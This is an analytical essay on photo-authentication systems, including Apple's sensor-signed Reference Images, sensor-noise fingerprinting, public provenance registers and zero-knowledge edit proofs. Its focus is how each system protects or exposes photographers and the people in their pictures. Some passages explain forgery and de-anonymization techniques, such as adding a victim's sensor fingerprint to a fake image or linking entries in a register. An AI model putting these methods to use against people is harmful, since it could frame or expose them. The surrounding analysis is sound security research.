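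InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers on Hacker News and Reddit objected that the system depends on Apple's cloud for anonymity and questioned whether people should use its pictures to verify identity.

Apple certifies the sensor, develops the picture, signs it and decides whether to revoke it. Much of this power isn't new, since Google and Nikon also certify their own devices and can withdraw that trust. But a Pixel's owner can sign a picture without sending it to Google, while nobody can finish a Reference Image without Apple. If Apple closed the service, or a government forced it to, undeveloped negatives would lose much of their value.

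Apple may also have an interest in a particular picture. Suppose that a worker photographs an accident in a factory that makes iPhones. Even if Apple can't see pictures during development, it can see this one once a newspaper prints it. Apple might then be able to revoke it. The revocation would attract attention, and Apple would be badly hurt if anyone showed that it had lied. But if Apple justified the revocation with a secret fraud model, the public would find it hard to check.

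Outsiders can examine Private Cloud Compute to some extent. Apple opened a research environment for it in 2024 and offered rewards for finding flaws. Readers commenting on MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) were unimpressed. One wrote that only a published outside audit of the internal servers would settle the matter, and predicted it would never happen. Apple (2026) has since published a report by outside auditors on how it sets up these servers. This answers part of the complaint, but the audit period ended in April 2026, before Reference Image launched, and the report covers Apple's controls over the set-up process, not the software that develops photographs.

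The decision not to use C2PA is harder to defend. In August, when the feature was known only from test software, PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27* warned that it might not work with anyone else's system. The open standard doesn't require a server to see the picture, since a Pixel signs on the phone, but a popular reply among MacRumors readers was that it probably does. A Pixel also signs without naming anybody, so Apple's own explanation is wrong at least for that phone. In a passage that Schneier quotes, Apple says that other systems "require a photographer or institution to vouch for an image using their own credentials".

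Apple's better argument is that C2PA lets software add signed records long after capture, so one compromised editing program can mislead the viewer. This justifies signing at the sensor, but it doesn't justify avoiding the common format. *Signing Right Away* proposes putting evidence of a protected sensor inside an ordinary C2PA manifest, and Apple could probably do something similar with its finished pictures.

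For now, according to Rechsteiner, viewing a Reference Image requires an iPhone, iPad or Mac with the latest operating system. Gizmodo reports that Apple lets other companies' apps display the pictures on those systems. That may be enough for a newsroom or a court, which can buy a Mac, but it doesn't help an Android user who sees the protest picture on social media and may be deciding whether to share it.

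Photographing a screen remains the easiest attack. Gregory points out that Apple's paper doesn't specify whether the fraud analysis looks for it, although developers of capture apps have long included such checks. A test of the sensor's noise alone might well miss it, since the sensor did record the light. But raw data may preserve the fine pattern of a screen's pixels better than a processed photo does, which would help Apple detect the attack.

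Apple's extra protection helps a viewer most when forgers would otherwise break into phones rather than photograph screens. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 real photographs carry a valid signature, and that forgers get 4 of every 1,000 fakes signed by photographing screens and 1 by breaking into phones. A signature then multiplies the odds that a picture is real by 0.2 / 0.005, or 40. If Apple stops every break-in but no photographed screens, the factor rises only to 50. If break-ins had instead gotten 10 of every 1,000 fakes signed, it would rise from about 14 to 50. Sensor signing is therefore most useful if exploits like Buchanan's become common, but photographed screens will still limit how strong the signature is as evidence until Apple deals with them too.

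## What a Reference Image reveals about photographer and subject

Apple wants a Reference Image to convince anyone who opens it that it's real, without identifying the woman who took it. Under its third requirement, privacy, Apple promises that an outside observer can't determine whether two Reference Images came from the same device, and that nobody, including Apple, sees what the pictures show. Neither promise covers a negative that the woman sends to a friend, her phone once the police have it, or what Apple itself knows about which phone took a picture.

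### What a stranger can learn

Anyone who downloads the protest picture will find Apple's signature on it, as on every other Reference Image. One of Schneier's readers corrected his line about linking pictures. The mistake may come from the servers' check that a sensor and a security chip belong to the same phone, but the servers don't publish which phone.

Other details still narrow down who took the picture. Only two phone models can take Reference Images. Yang (杨, 2026) reports in *苹果首次公开iPhone图像防伪技术，给照片加上“身份证”*, a Chinese summary of Apple's document, that iPhones sold for mainland China can't switch on Reference mode. A Reference Image of a street in Shanghai therefore probably came from a phone bought elsewhere, and only a few people there may have been carrying one.

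Gregory gives Apple credit for not relying on location data. But the perspective of a photograph shows roughly where the photographer stood, and the signed time window shows when. A narrower window makes the picture more convincing, but it also makes the photographer easier to find, because the police have less security camera footage to watch. They would have seven minutes of footage for a seven-minute window, and about a hundred times as much for a window of twelve and a half hours.

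The window's start and end times could also link pictures from the same phone. A phone that fetches a timestamp token every 15 minutes uses the same token for every picture taken between fetches. Two phones that fetch tokens at unrelated moments have a 1 in 900 chance of fetching in the same second of that cycle. If finished pictures showed the window to the second, two anonymous pictures with windows starting at 14:05:17 would very likely be from one phone, unless hundreds of people nearby were using the mode. Apple can prevent this by rounding the times outward, which makes the window slightly less precise, and it would have to do so under its own privacy requirement.

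Revocation is harder to hide, because when Apple revokes a whole sensor, all of its pictures stop passing the check. Apple says it can revoke a sensor "without revealing which images came from the same sensor", in a passage quoted by another reader of Schneier's article. But somebody who had collected Reference Images and rechecked them every day would notice if forty failed on the same day. Apple could hide the connection by revoking many sensors at once. If one update covered 50 sensors with 40 pictures each, two pictures chosen at random from it would share a sensor only about 2% of the time (39 in 1,999), compared with always if the update covered a single sensor. Apple could also spread one sensor's revocations over several weeks, but then any forgeries among them would stay valid for longer.

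The same reader worried that someone might deliberately compromise a journalist's phone to invalidate her evidence. Doing so could also identify her. If police seized the woman's phone and got its sensor revoked, they could check which anonymous protest pictures failed verification soon afterwards. Nobody appears to have tried this, and whether it would work depends on how Apple publishes revocations.

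### What Apple keeps

Before a finished picture gets its signature, Apple's servers send the revocation service the picture's unique ID, the sensor's ID and the fraud score. Yang explains that the service stores these and updates the sensor's running score, and that the picture's ID comes from the hash of the finished JPEG. The service never receives the picture. MacRumors described a privacy notice in the August test software under which Apple likewise received sensor data, a hash and the assessment result, but not the raw photo.

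Apple has taken care elsewhere to avoid learning more than it needs. Phones request timestamps through Oblivious HTTP, which sends each request through a relay that can't read it. The relay doesn't pass on the phone's internet address to the timestamp service, so the relay and the service would have to cooperate to link a request to an address. A viewer's device checks a Reference Image against a revocation list it has already downloaded, so Apple doesn't learn which picture she is viewing.

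The promise that Apple can't see the pictures depends on Private Cloud Compute. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple’s Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the part that runs on phones to evaluate its privacy, and opened interfaces that Apple keeps closed so they could send their own queries. Outsiders can therefore test some of the system without relying on Apple's description. But their study dates from May 2026, before Reference Image existed, and they reverse-engineered only the phone's end of the connection.

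Apple could probably trace the sensor ID to a customer's name. The factory record ties each sensor to one iPhone, and a customer's Apple Account holds her contact and payment details, along with her device's name, serial number and other hardware identifiers. Apple hasn't said that it joins these records for Reference Images, but it would need only a searchable copy of the factory records to do so.

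### A court with an order

Suppose a prosecutor wants to know who photographed the police charge. He gives Apple a copy of the signed picture, and Apple computes the ID, finds the sensor and looks up the phone and its owner. He could also start from a phone and ask for the ID of every picture it has had signed. The IDs don't show what is in the pictures, but the police can compare them with the IDs of anonymously published Reference Images. With an order covering three hundred pictures of the protest, they could group the pictures by the phone that took them without knowing any names in advance.

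Apple creates the ID when it develops a picture, so a negative that the woman never develops leaves no entry in the record. A screenshot, or a copy that a social network has compressed again, has a different hash, so the police can't match it to an entry unless they find the original file. A match identifies only the phone that took the picture, which she may have borrowed or since sold. If somebody accused her of taking a particular Reference Image, the record could also clear her by showing that the picture came from another sensor.

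In the passage that Schneier quotes, Apple says that the revocation service "does not allow for public access to this record". That wording doesn't rule out access by a court, and Apple doesn't appear to mention court orders or how long it keeps the entries in its explanation of the system. Under its general privacy policy (Apple, 2025), the company treats any data it can link to a person as personal data, wherever that person lives. That definition very probably covers the record, but prosecutors do ask companies for personal data.

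The public might not hear of such an order. *Apple Challenges UK Secrecy Over iCloud Encryption Order* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Apple went to a London tribunal in September 2026 to challenge the British government's refusal to confirm an order about encrypted data. Apple argued that the secrecy prevents meaningful public discussion. The dispute is about iCloud, Apple's online storage service, but a government that keeps one kind of order secret could keep other kinds secret too.

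The contents of pictures are better protected than the identities of photographers. If a government ordered Apple to copy pictures during development, Apple would have to change the software on its servers. Phones send negatives only to servers that can prove they run a version listed in the public log, so outside experts would have a chance of noticing the change. But Apple could search the revocation record to identify a photographer without changing that software, and nobody outside Apple could tell.

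Apple could limit the risk by deleting entries after, say, two years, but it could then no longer revoke a sensor's older pictures if somebody later found that a forger had used the sensor. Google favored privacy in this trade-off when it promised not to log which certificates it gives to which phone. If Apple published how long it keeps entries, photographers would at least know how long they are exposed.

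### Sharing the negative by mistake

An undeveloped negative carries a signature made with the phone's own keys, along with the phone's hardware record. Apple warns on its support page, which a reader quotes under Schneier's article, that a Reference mode photo shared before development may include sensitive information such as the phone's serial number. It may also include the full frame, even if the photographer zoomed in.

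The full frame matters because every close-up in Reference mode relies on digital zoom. At a zoom factor of *z*, the picture on her screen shows

1 / z²

of what the sensor recorded. At 2x she sees a quarter of the scene, and at 4x about 6%. The other 94% is still in the negative. It could show the friend standing beside her, or the door of the building she was photographing from.

| What she sends | Phone's serial number | Scene outside the zoom | What she erased while editing |
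|---|---|---|---|
| Edited photo, exported without extra data | No | No | No |
| Finished Reference Image | No | Apparently not | Yes |
| Undeveloped negative | Possibly | Yes | Yes |

She can easily send the wrong one. 9to5Mac's *Apple is working on a way to authenticate that a photo came* describes the sharing options in the August test version. Choosing to include all photo data could send the hardware identifiers and any uncropped footage. A separate setting for USB transfers, "Transfer with Provenance", could do the same for photos she hadn't yet developed. A careful source may well choose these options to give a newspaper as much proof as possible.

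Some photographers will want the serial number in the file. One commenter on Schneier's blog contrasted a whistleblower, who wants no evidence linking her to a picture, with a copyright holder, who wants hard evidence that it is his. A finished Reference Image suits the whistleblower but does little for the copyright holder, because Apple's signature is the same whoever took the picture. He can show that the picture came from his phone if he keeps the negative. But by default the phone deletes the negative 30 days after development, and he may not discover that somebody has stolen his picture until long after that.

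### If the police take the phone

Apple's protections against outsiders don't help much if the police have the woman's phone and can unlock it. If its photo library contains the Reference Image that a newspaper published anonymously, the police can compare the two files bit for bit. The negative may still be among the deleted photos, where a photographer who thinks the process ends with development could forget about it.

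The police could also develop negatives that she had chosen to leave undeveloped. The phone offers this option to whoever is using it, so an officer could probably turn an unpublished picture into one that carries Apple's signature. She might have kept such a picture private because it showed the man in the green jacket handing somebody a bottle. If she had used the ordinary camera mode, the police would have the same picture, but only their own word that nobody had altered it.

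If a photographer empties her deleted photos folder after development, she removes one copy of this evidence, but she also loses the best proof that she took the picture if she ever wants credit for it. A photographer in danger will probably want to empty it anyway.

### The fingerprint in the sensor

Investigators can sometimes link unsigned pictures to the camera that took them. A sensor's pixels respond slightly differently to light because no factory can make them identical, so one pixel may record slightly more than its neighbour every time. This pattern, called photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU), is too faint to see, but it stays much the same for years and differs from one sensor to the next.

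For each pixel, a simplified model is

I = I₀(1 + K) + Θ

where *I* is the recorded brightness, *I₀* the true brightness, *K* the pixel's small constant error and Θ all other noise. To estimate *K*, an investigator collects pictures from the camera, typically a few dozen. She runs each through a filter *F* that removes noise, and subtracts the result from the original to get the leftover noise *W*. She then averages the leftovers, giving bright pixels more weight because they reveal the error more clearly:

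W = I − F(I)

K̂ = Σ WᵢIᵢ / Σ Iᵢ²

To test a new picture, she extracts its leftover noise in the same way and measures how well it correlates with *I* × *K̂*. If the picture came from another camera, the correlation should be close to zero. With *n* independent pixels, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 1/√*n*, which is 0.0003 for 12 million pixels. A correlation of only 0.01 would be about 35 times as large. Real pixels aren't fully independent, so the true margin is smaller, but such a faint pattern is still usable because there are so many pixels.

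The method worked very well on ordinary cameras. *Large Scale Test of Sensor Fingerprint Camera Identification* (Goljan, Fridrich and Filler, 2009) tested it on more than a million Flickr pictures from 6,896 cameras of 150 models. It missed 2.4% of true matches and wrongly matched about 2.4 in 100,000 pictures to a camera that hadn't taken them. This accuracy is impressive if the police already suspect one woman and test her phone, but the method is much weaker for a search. If they compared the protest picture with the fingerprints of a million cameras, they should expect about 24 false matches alongside the right one.

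Modern phones make the results less reliable. They merge several frames, correct for shaking hands, remove noise and sharpen edges, so a pixel in the finished picture no longer corresponds exactly to one pixel on the sensor. This can hide a true match. Phones of the same model also run the same software and may leave similar traces, which can create a false match. Iuliani, Fontani and Piva (2021), in *A Leak in PRNU Based Source Identification*, compared more than 240,000 pairs of pictures from 54 recent smartphone models and found high false alarm rates on many Samsung, Xiaomi and Huawei phones. An expert who quotes the 2009 error rate for a recent phone could badly mislead a court.

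Reference Images may restore some of the method's old accuracy, because Apple processes them so lightly that more of the pattern should survive than in an ordinary iPhone photo. This is an inference, since nobody appears to have published a test. If it is right, the pictures most at risk are two Reference Images from the same phone, one published anonymously and the other under the photographer's name. The undeveloped negative should give the clearest fingerprint.

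Apple might already prevent this by measuring each sensor's pattern at the factory and correcting for it during development. Because the pattern is the sensor's error, correcting for it would also make the picture more faithful to the scene. An imperfect correction would still leave traces. Apple's requirement that an outside observer can't match two pictures covers observers who analyse noise, so researchers could use two phones and a few hundred pictures to test whether Apple meets it. Until somebody does, a photographer who needs anonymity shouldn't post Reference Images under her own name from the phone she uses for anonymous ones.

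The fingerprint can also convict the wrong person. Suppose a forger wants the police to believe that the woman photographed the inside of a military base. He estimates her camera's fingerprint from pictures she has posted online, takes an image *J* made by AI or another camera, and adds her pattern:

J′ = J(1 + αK̂)

He chooses the strength α so that the match looks natural. If he started from another camera's picture, he also has to suppress that camera's pattern. An investigator who runs the usual test will then conclude that the woman's phone took the picture.

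Goljan, Fridrich and Chen (2011) developed a defence in *Defending Against Fingerprint-Copy Attack in Sensor-Based Camera Identification*. The forger's estimate contains the fingerprint and a little of the random noise from every picture he used. If the woman still has those pictures, an expert can compare each of them with the forgery. A picture the forger used will resemble the forgery more closely than it would if the two shared only the fingerprint. The defence gets weaker as the forger averages more pictures, because each contributes less noise.

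Clean pictures would help him too. Averaging reduces random noise by a factor of the square root of the number of pictures, so if light processing left the pattern twice as strong relative to the noise, he would need only about a quarter as many. He still couldn't put Apple's signature on the result. But most pictures have no signature, and a court might not be suspicious if a picture she had supposedly taken in secret lacked one.

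### The person who never opted in

Apple calls Reference mode opt-in, which is true for the phone's owner but not for the man in the green jacket. He can't tell from the street whether the phone pointed at him is in Reference mode, and he may not find out for years, because the photographer can keep the negative and develop it whenever she wants.

This delay could do particular harm in private life. A man might take an intimate picture of his girlfriend in Reference mode, then develop it after she has left him and told everyone that a leaked copy is fake. The time window would show that the picture dates from their relationship. Apple couldn't refuse to sign it, since the company built its servers so that it can't see what it is signing. This protects the photographer's privacy, but it also means that nobody checks whether the person in the picture agreed to it.

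Apple could in principle help afterwards by revoking that one picture, though it describes revocation as a remedy for fraudulent images, and this one is real. If Apple also revoked intimate pictures published without consent, viewers would have to understand that a revoked picture isn't necessarily fake, or the revocations would mislead them. Apple would also have to look at the pictures people complained about, because the policeman who broke the marcher's arm could make the same request. An exception limited to sexual images seems workable, and it would restore some of the deniability that these victims lose when pictures are signed.

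The woman at the protest may try to protect the man by blurring his face, but the blur changes only her ordinary photo. The Reference Image still shows him. Apple's signature covers the whole JPEG, so blurring his face there would invalidate the signature, and she could no longer use that file to prove the picture is real.

Other people may press her to choose the proof. Apple encourages viewers to compare the two versions side by side to check for edits, so an editor, an insurer or an angry commenter who knows that she owns an iPhone 18 Pro may ask for the Reference Image even where no law requires one. She may not have it, because the mode has to be on before the shot and people can rarely retake a photo of a police charge. Many photographers couldn't use the mode at all when the phone came out. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026)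 reports that it wasn't available in China, and that people in the EU could view Reference Images but not take them.

How much a refusal should count against a photographer depends on how many honest photographers would also fail to produce a Reference Image. Suppose that 30% of honest owners of these phones had the mode on, and that a fifth of those would refuse to share the image in order to protect somebody. Then 70% have nothing to show and another 6% won't show it, so 76% fail to produce one. Even if no forger could produce one, a refusal would multiply the odds that her picture is real by 0.76, which is a small reduction. If 95% had the mode on, the factor would be 0.24 (5% with nothing to show plus 19% who refuse), and viewers should trust her picture much less. If, even then, no honest photographer refused, the factor would fall to 0.05. Photographers who routinely decline to hand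 over Reference Images therefore make it easier for others to decline when they need to hide a face.

She could show the Reference Image only to her editor, who would check it and publish the blurred version. Readers would then have to trust the newspaper, as they did before cameras signed photographs. The newspaper shouldn't keep a copy, because the police could demand it, and it would show the man's face with Apple's signature attached.

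## Keeping the proof in a public register

When a website strips the manifest from a photograph, it also removes the signature, and the reader has nothing left to check. A public register avoids this by keeping the proof outside the file. The camera or its maker publishes the picture's hash in a list that anyone can search, and a reader who finds a copy without a manifest computes the hash and looks it up.

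Reuters tried this with Canon in 2023. Canon's *Reuters new proof of concept employs authentication system* (2023) describes how the photojournalist Violeta Santos Moura used a prototype camera that hashed and signed each picture with its time, date and location. The system entered the pictures in a public blockchain and updated the record whenever Reuters' picture desk changed one. A blockchain is a list that many computers copy, in which each batch of entries contains a hash of the batch before. Altering or deleting an old entry is hard because the later hashes would no longer match and the other copies would expose the change.

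Starling Lab's *Reuters and Canon Deploy Verifiable Photo Newswire* notes that the trial needed specially modified cameras. It suited a news agency because the agency's customers, unlike most people on social media, receive exactly the file that was sent.

### ETH Zurich's signing chip

In March 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university, and their partners presented a chip that could supply a public register. *In-sensor cryptographic signature generation for linking a physical process* (Cardes, Bürgel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the chip combines a sensor, a unit that continuously hashes pieces of the recording, and a unit that signs the hashes. The system uploads the signed hashes to a public repository, so the recording can stay private.

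The prototype measures voltages from heart cells and is not a camera. The laboratory had studied such cells long before it planned a tamper-evident sensor in 2017. IOB's *As deepfakes rise, a chip could bring back trust* (2026), published by the Basel eye research institute that helped develop the chip, says that cameras could use the technology "in principle". By July a team in Basel was developing a camera sensor, according to DW's *How camera sensors and AI could help detect deepfakes* (2026). PetaPixel's *Researchers Come Up With Foolproof Method to Certify Real Photos* points out that manufacturers would have to redesign their sensors, whereas they can add C2PA signing through firmware. Apple has since sold phones with a signing sensor, so the obstacle is probably cost.

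A register for photographs is also still a proposal. ETH Zurich's *Chips designed to help identify deepfakes* (2026) says camera makers could write the signatures into a public ledger, and anyone could compare an entry with the original data. For a photograph, the original data would be the sensor's raw output, so viewers of a finished JPEG would need a trusted converter, as they do with Apple's system. They would also have to trust whoever certified the chip's key, so Felix Franke, one of the chip's developers, goes too far when he says it is "barely of any relevance" whether the people and technology handling the data are trustworthy.

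IOB adds that users can trace each data point to the exact device that produced it. This is useful in a laboratory, but it would be dangerous in a public register of photographs because a lasting key would link all of a camera's entries, including those for unpublished pictures. Police who had identified the protest photographer's key could see that her camera took forty more pictures during the march. ETH Zurich doesn't mention this problem in its announcement. One-use keys like Google's would largely solve it.

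### A register run by several organisations

*The Birthmark Standard*, which Sam Ryan published in February 2026, gives much more attention to the photographer's privacy. It also aims to take verification away from companies by having press freedom groups, fact-checking networks and journalism organisations run the register together. That coalition doesn't exist yet, and Ryan regards forming it as the main remaining challenge.

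Each entry would take 153 bytes. It contains a SHA-256 hash of the pixels, a number showing how heavily software has edited the picture, and the hash of the earlier version if there was one. It also names the two servers that submitted it and gives the time of submission, rounded to ten minutes. At a million pictures a day, the register would grow by

153 × 1,000,000 × 365 ≈ 56 billion bytes

or 56 gigabytes, a year. At five billion a day, the specification's figure for worldwide use, it would grow by about 280 terabytes a year.

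Anyone could look up a picture in the register, but only approved cameras could add one. The manufacturer and two independent servers would have to approve each entry, and then at least 67% of the organisations running the register would have to accept it. With the recommended ten organisations, the register would still work if three were dishonest.

Some factories map each sensor's pixel errors so that the camera can correct them, and Birthmark uses a hash of this map as a secret fingerprint to recognise a genuine camera. Phones normally have no such map, so an app takes 20 pictures, generates a key from their noise and discards the noise pattern. Neither method proves that a later picture came from the sensor, because the camera or phone only presents a stored secret. An intruder who controlled a phone could presumably register an AI image, much as Buchanan got one signed on a Pixel.

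Ryan ran the whole process on a Raspberry Pi with a Sony sensor. Based on benchmarks of similar operations, he projects that it would add under 100 milliseconds of work for the camera and that a lookup would take under half a second. It is premature to call the design ready for production, as he does.

### Who learns which camera took the picture

Birthmark tries to protect the woman at the protest by giving each organisation only part of the information. Her camera sends two servers the image hash and a certificate containing the camera's encrypted sensor fingerprint. Over a thousand cameras share each encryption key, so the key's number doesn't identify her camera. Each server passes only the certificate to the manufacturer, which decrypts the fingerprint, checks it against a list of genuine cameras and signs an approval. The published entry leaves out the fingerprint.

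| Who | Sensor fingerprint | Image hash |
|---|---|---|
| Either server | No | Yes |
| Manufacturer | Yes | Not directly |
| Anyone reading the register | No | Yes |
| One server and the manufacturer together | Yes | Yes |

A server operator and the manufacturer can connect the picture to a sensor by comparing their logs and matching the encrypted fingerprint. They then need production records to find the camera's serial number. Ryan counts these records as a third, independent barrier, but they also belong to the manufacturer. Court orders to two organisations could therefore be enough to identify the camera, if both had kept the necessary logs. Using two servers makes forgery harder but gives investigators a second place to look for the image hash.

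The manufacturer may not even need a server's help. The certificate also contains a hash of the camera's part of the entry:

r = H(image hash, edit level, earlier version's hash, optional details)

The register publishes all of these inputs, so the manufacturer could compute *r* for every public entry and look for the value it saw in the certificate. An ordinary computer could do this for a year's 365 million entries within minutes. The specification as written therefore seems to fail to provide its central guarantee.

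Ryan checked the design with ProVerif, a program that searches for ways an attacker could tell two runs of a protocol apart. It found no problem, but in his model the servers forward only the encrypted fingerprint, without *r*. The attacker in the model can watch the network but doesn't have the manufacturer's decryption key, so the test doesn't show what the manufacturer could learn.

Adding a random value to *r* would fix this, if the servers and the register's operators used the value for checking and then discarded it without showing it to the manufacturer. Timing could still expose the woman while few people used the system. At a million pictures a day, about 7,000 entries share each ten-minute period, but at a thousand a day only about seven do. Birthmark would widen the periods to 20 or 30 minutes at quiet times, which would raise the seven entries to at most about 21.

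Photographers can also include short hashes of the time, the place and their own identity. The camera computes these with a random value that it stores in the photograph's EXIF data. Ryan writes that an attacker who had this value would still need 2⁶⁴ guesses, but guessing a name, like guessing the GPS position in a redacted manifest, takes far fewer. If the police had the original file and knew how the camera recorded names, they could test a list of 5,000 accredited journalists in a moment.

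### A picture stolen six years later

Suppose a teacher takes an intimate photograph of herself in June 2027, and her phone registers it automatically. She shows it to nobody and removes all the metadata. In 2033 a thief copies the file from her old laptop and posts it online, and she says that AI made it. Anyone with an exact copy can hash the pixels and find the 2027 entry, which shows that the picture existed six years before the theft and that a manufacturer had approved the camera that submitted it.

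The register's hash covers only the pixels, so deleting the metadata from her copy doesn't affect it. If the phone had put the proof only in the file, deleting the metadata would have removed it, and the thief would have had an ordinary picture with no trustworthy date. Because the picture is registered, she can no longer suggest that the thief invented it after breaking into her laptop, since he would have had to register it six years earlier.

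The date helps the thief, although it wouldn't prove on its own that a camera took the picture, since people could already make convincing AI images in 2027. The manufacturer's approval helps him more. Birthmark can bar a camera from adding new entries, but nobody can delete old ones. A permanent register could even let signatures designed to expire serve as evidence for longer, by proving that they existed before the expiry date.

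She could have protected herself by changing a few pixels and destroying every copy of the original. The stolen version would then have had no entry in the register. But few people would think of this, and one forgotten backup would defeat it.

The register can also connect a censored picture to the original. If the woman at the protest blurs the green-jacketed man's face and registers the new version as an edit, its entry includes the hash of the unblurred picture. The hash doesn't reveal his face, but if the police later find the original on her laptop, they can use the hash to prove that the published picture was made from it.

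For registers of this kind, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, suggested storing a hash on the blockchain and the personal data elsewhere (EDPB, 2025). It wrote that once the data is deleted, the proof alone "can't be used to identify anyone". That is true only if every copy of the data is gone, and the teacher can't delete the thief's copy.

The board's final guidelines, adopted in July 2026, are stricter. Under them, a hash of personal data is still personal data, and a hash computed without a salt or secret key generally gives too little protection on a public blockchain, according to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026). Birthmark's image hash uses neither, so the design would probably need changes before anyone could use it in the EU. The board does prefer registers that only approved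 organisations can write to, which counts in Birthmark's favour.

PPC Land also describes a better method in the guidelines, a cryptographic commitment that hides its contents perfectly. One standard version combines the picture's hash *h* with a random secret *r*:

C = gʰ kʳ mod p

where *g*, *k* and *p* are suitably chosen public numbers. The register stores only *C*. For any other picture's hash there is some secret that would give the same *C*, so once the teacher deletes *r*, the entry fits every picture equally well and no longer says anything about hers. If she had deleted it before the theft, the thief would have had no proof.

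However, a reader who wants to check a picture would then need *r* as well as the pixels. Somebody would have to send *r* as metadata with the file, and websites would strip it. If strangers can verify a picture from its pixels alone, its owner can't withdraw the proof by deleting a secret. The commitment is clearly better for private photographs, but a news agency that wants readers to check its pictures may reasonably prefer the permanent hash.

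### Copies that no longer match

Compressing a JPEG again changes many of its pixels, so its hash no longer matches the one in Birthmark's register. Even two programs opening the same JPEG can produce slightly different pixels. The protest picture would therefore have no matching entry after most social networks had processed it. Yet Ryan says that Birthmark's records survive compression, cropping and all other processing by social networks, which was the main reason for building the register. Ryan suggests that platforms could register each altered copy and link it to the original, but the system would then depend on the companies that now strip manifests.

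Recompression gives the teacher little protection. Her colleagues might not find a match for the copy they saw online, but the thief still has the exact file and can show it to anyone who doubts him.

A register could instead store perceptual fingerprints, which C2PA already allows as soft bindings. OpenOrigins (2025), a company that sells provenance tools, describes a system that uses them and shows exactly where somebody has edited an image compared with the original. To find altered copies, a search has to accept fingerprints that differ by a few bits, and the more it accepts, the more unrelated pictures it finds. If fingerprints were 64 random bits, the chance that an unrelated picture would match within *d* bits would be

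P = [C(64, 0) + C(64, 1) + … + C(64, d)] / 2⁶⁴

where C(64, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* of the 64 bits. In a register with 365 million entries, one search would give these results:

| Differing bits allowed | Chance of matching one unrelated entry | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | Practically none |
| 5 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.00016 |
| 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.6 |

Real fingerprints would probably match by accident more often than random numbers do, because photographs resemble one another. Two people photographing the same monument may get nearly the same fingerprint. Longer fingerprints reduce accidental matches, but they can't reliably distinguish a compressed photograph from one in which somebody has replaced a small face.

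Changing a few pixels also no longer protects the teacher if the register uses perceptual fingerprints, because similar pictures have similar fingerprints. The police could search the register for entries close to a published protest photograph, and might discover that somebody had registered other pictures of the same moment, even if nobody had published them.

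## Proving an edit without showing the original

Suppose a waiter in a café doorway saw the policeman break the marcher's arm, and the woman's photograph shows all three. A newspaper wants to print it with the waiter's face blurred. Blurring changes the pixels, so the picture no longer matches the camera's signature or any hash in a register. The newspaper could show that it changed nothing else by publishing the signed original, but the police would then know who the witness is. It could instead ask readers to trust an editing program, as with C2PA, or a company's servers, as with Apple.

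Suppose a newspaper blurs a waiter's face in a signed photograph. With a zero-knowledge proof, readers don't have to take the newspaper's word that it changed nothing else. The newspaper keeps the original and publishes the blurred picture with a proof that a camera signed some original and that blurring one area of that original gives exactly this picture. Anyone can check the proof, and it reveals nothing about the waiter's face that the blurred picture doesn't show.

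### The public claim and the secret picture

Datta, Chen and Boneh, in *VerITAS*, describe the task in a form that fits most of these systems. Write *w* for the original photograph, σ for the camera's signature, *f* for the edit, *x* for the published picture and *pk* for the camera's public key. The newspaper proves that it knows a *w* and a σ for which

f(w) = x and Verify(pk, H(w), σ) is true

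Readers receive the public key, the edited photo and a description of the edit, while the original photo and its signature stay secret. A reader's browser must also check the edit against a list of acceptable ones, such as the list the Associated Press publishes for its photographers. Without that check, a forger could define the edit as replacing every pixel with a fake image and still produce a valid proof.

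Software then has to write the edit as equations. A simple blur replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 by 3 square around it. Suppose the brightness values of nine pixels on the waiter's cheek add up to 1,085. Pixels hold whole numbers, so the blurred value is 120, with 5 left over:

1,085 = 9 × 120 + 5

For every blurred pixel, the newspaper proves that nine values between 0 and 255 and a remainder between 0 and 8 satisfy such an equation. Outside the blurred area, each published pixel must equal the original one. Further equations describe the hash and the signature using the same secret values, so the newspaper can't blur one picture and use the signature from another.

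A full photograph produces many millions of equations. The software encodes them as polynomials, and the newspaper has to commit to these before it learns the random point at which they will be tested. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so if there are *p* possible test points, a false claim passes one test with a probability of at most

d / p

With *d* around 30 million and *p* around 2²⁵⁶, that is less than one in 10⁶⁹. Random values mixed into the commitments keep the answers from revealing secret pixels. A hash of the commitments determines the test point, so the newspaper can give every reader the same proof instead of answering questions from each of them.

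None of this helps if the newspaper chooses a bad blur. Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *ZK-IMG*, warn that the published picture may itself leak what the edit failed to hide. A 3 by 3 average barely changes a face that is hundreds of pixels wide. Readers also know the exact blur, so every blurred pixel gives them an equation about the secret ones. They end up with roughly as many equations as unknowns, and rounding is the main obstacle to solving them. A black box is much safer. Its equation is

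new pixel = k × old pixel

where *k* is 0 inside the box and 1 outside. Every pixel in the box becomes 0 whatever it was before.

The remainders can leak information too. VerITAS keeps them secret for blurs but gives them to readers when it proves that a picture was converted to grey. Greiner, Mowery and Soni (2026) point out in *HyperVerITAS* that readers could use them to reconstruct the original closely. On average, about 65,000 colours share each grey level, but only about 660 share both a grey level and a remainder. If the newspaper had removed the colour so that nobody would recognise a man by his green jacket, the proof might reveal its colour. Greiner and colleagues keep these remainders secret in their own system.

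### From a thumbnail to a full photograph

*PhotoProof* (Naveh and Tromer, 2016) was the first full design. It lets an administrator choose any set of permitted edits. Each editor needs only the latest version of the picture and its proof to make a new proof that covers the picture's whole history. The newspaper could black out the waiter's face, destroy the original and still crop the picture a week later. Police who searched the newsroom would then find no more of the picture than readers had already seen.

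The prototype worked on pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, about the size of a thumbnail. It could crop, flip and rotate them and change their brightness or contrast, but not blur them. Each edit took 306 seconds to prove on a desktop computer and needed a proving key of 2.6 gigabytes. At the same rate per pixel, an edit to a 30-megapixel photograph would take six and a half days to prove and need a key of nearly five terabytes.

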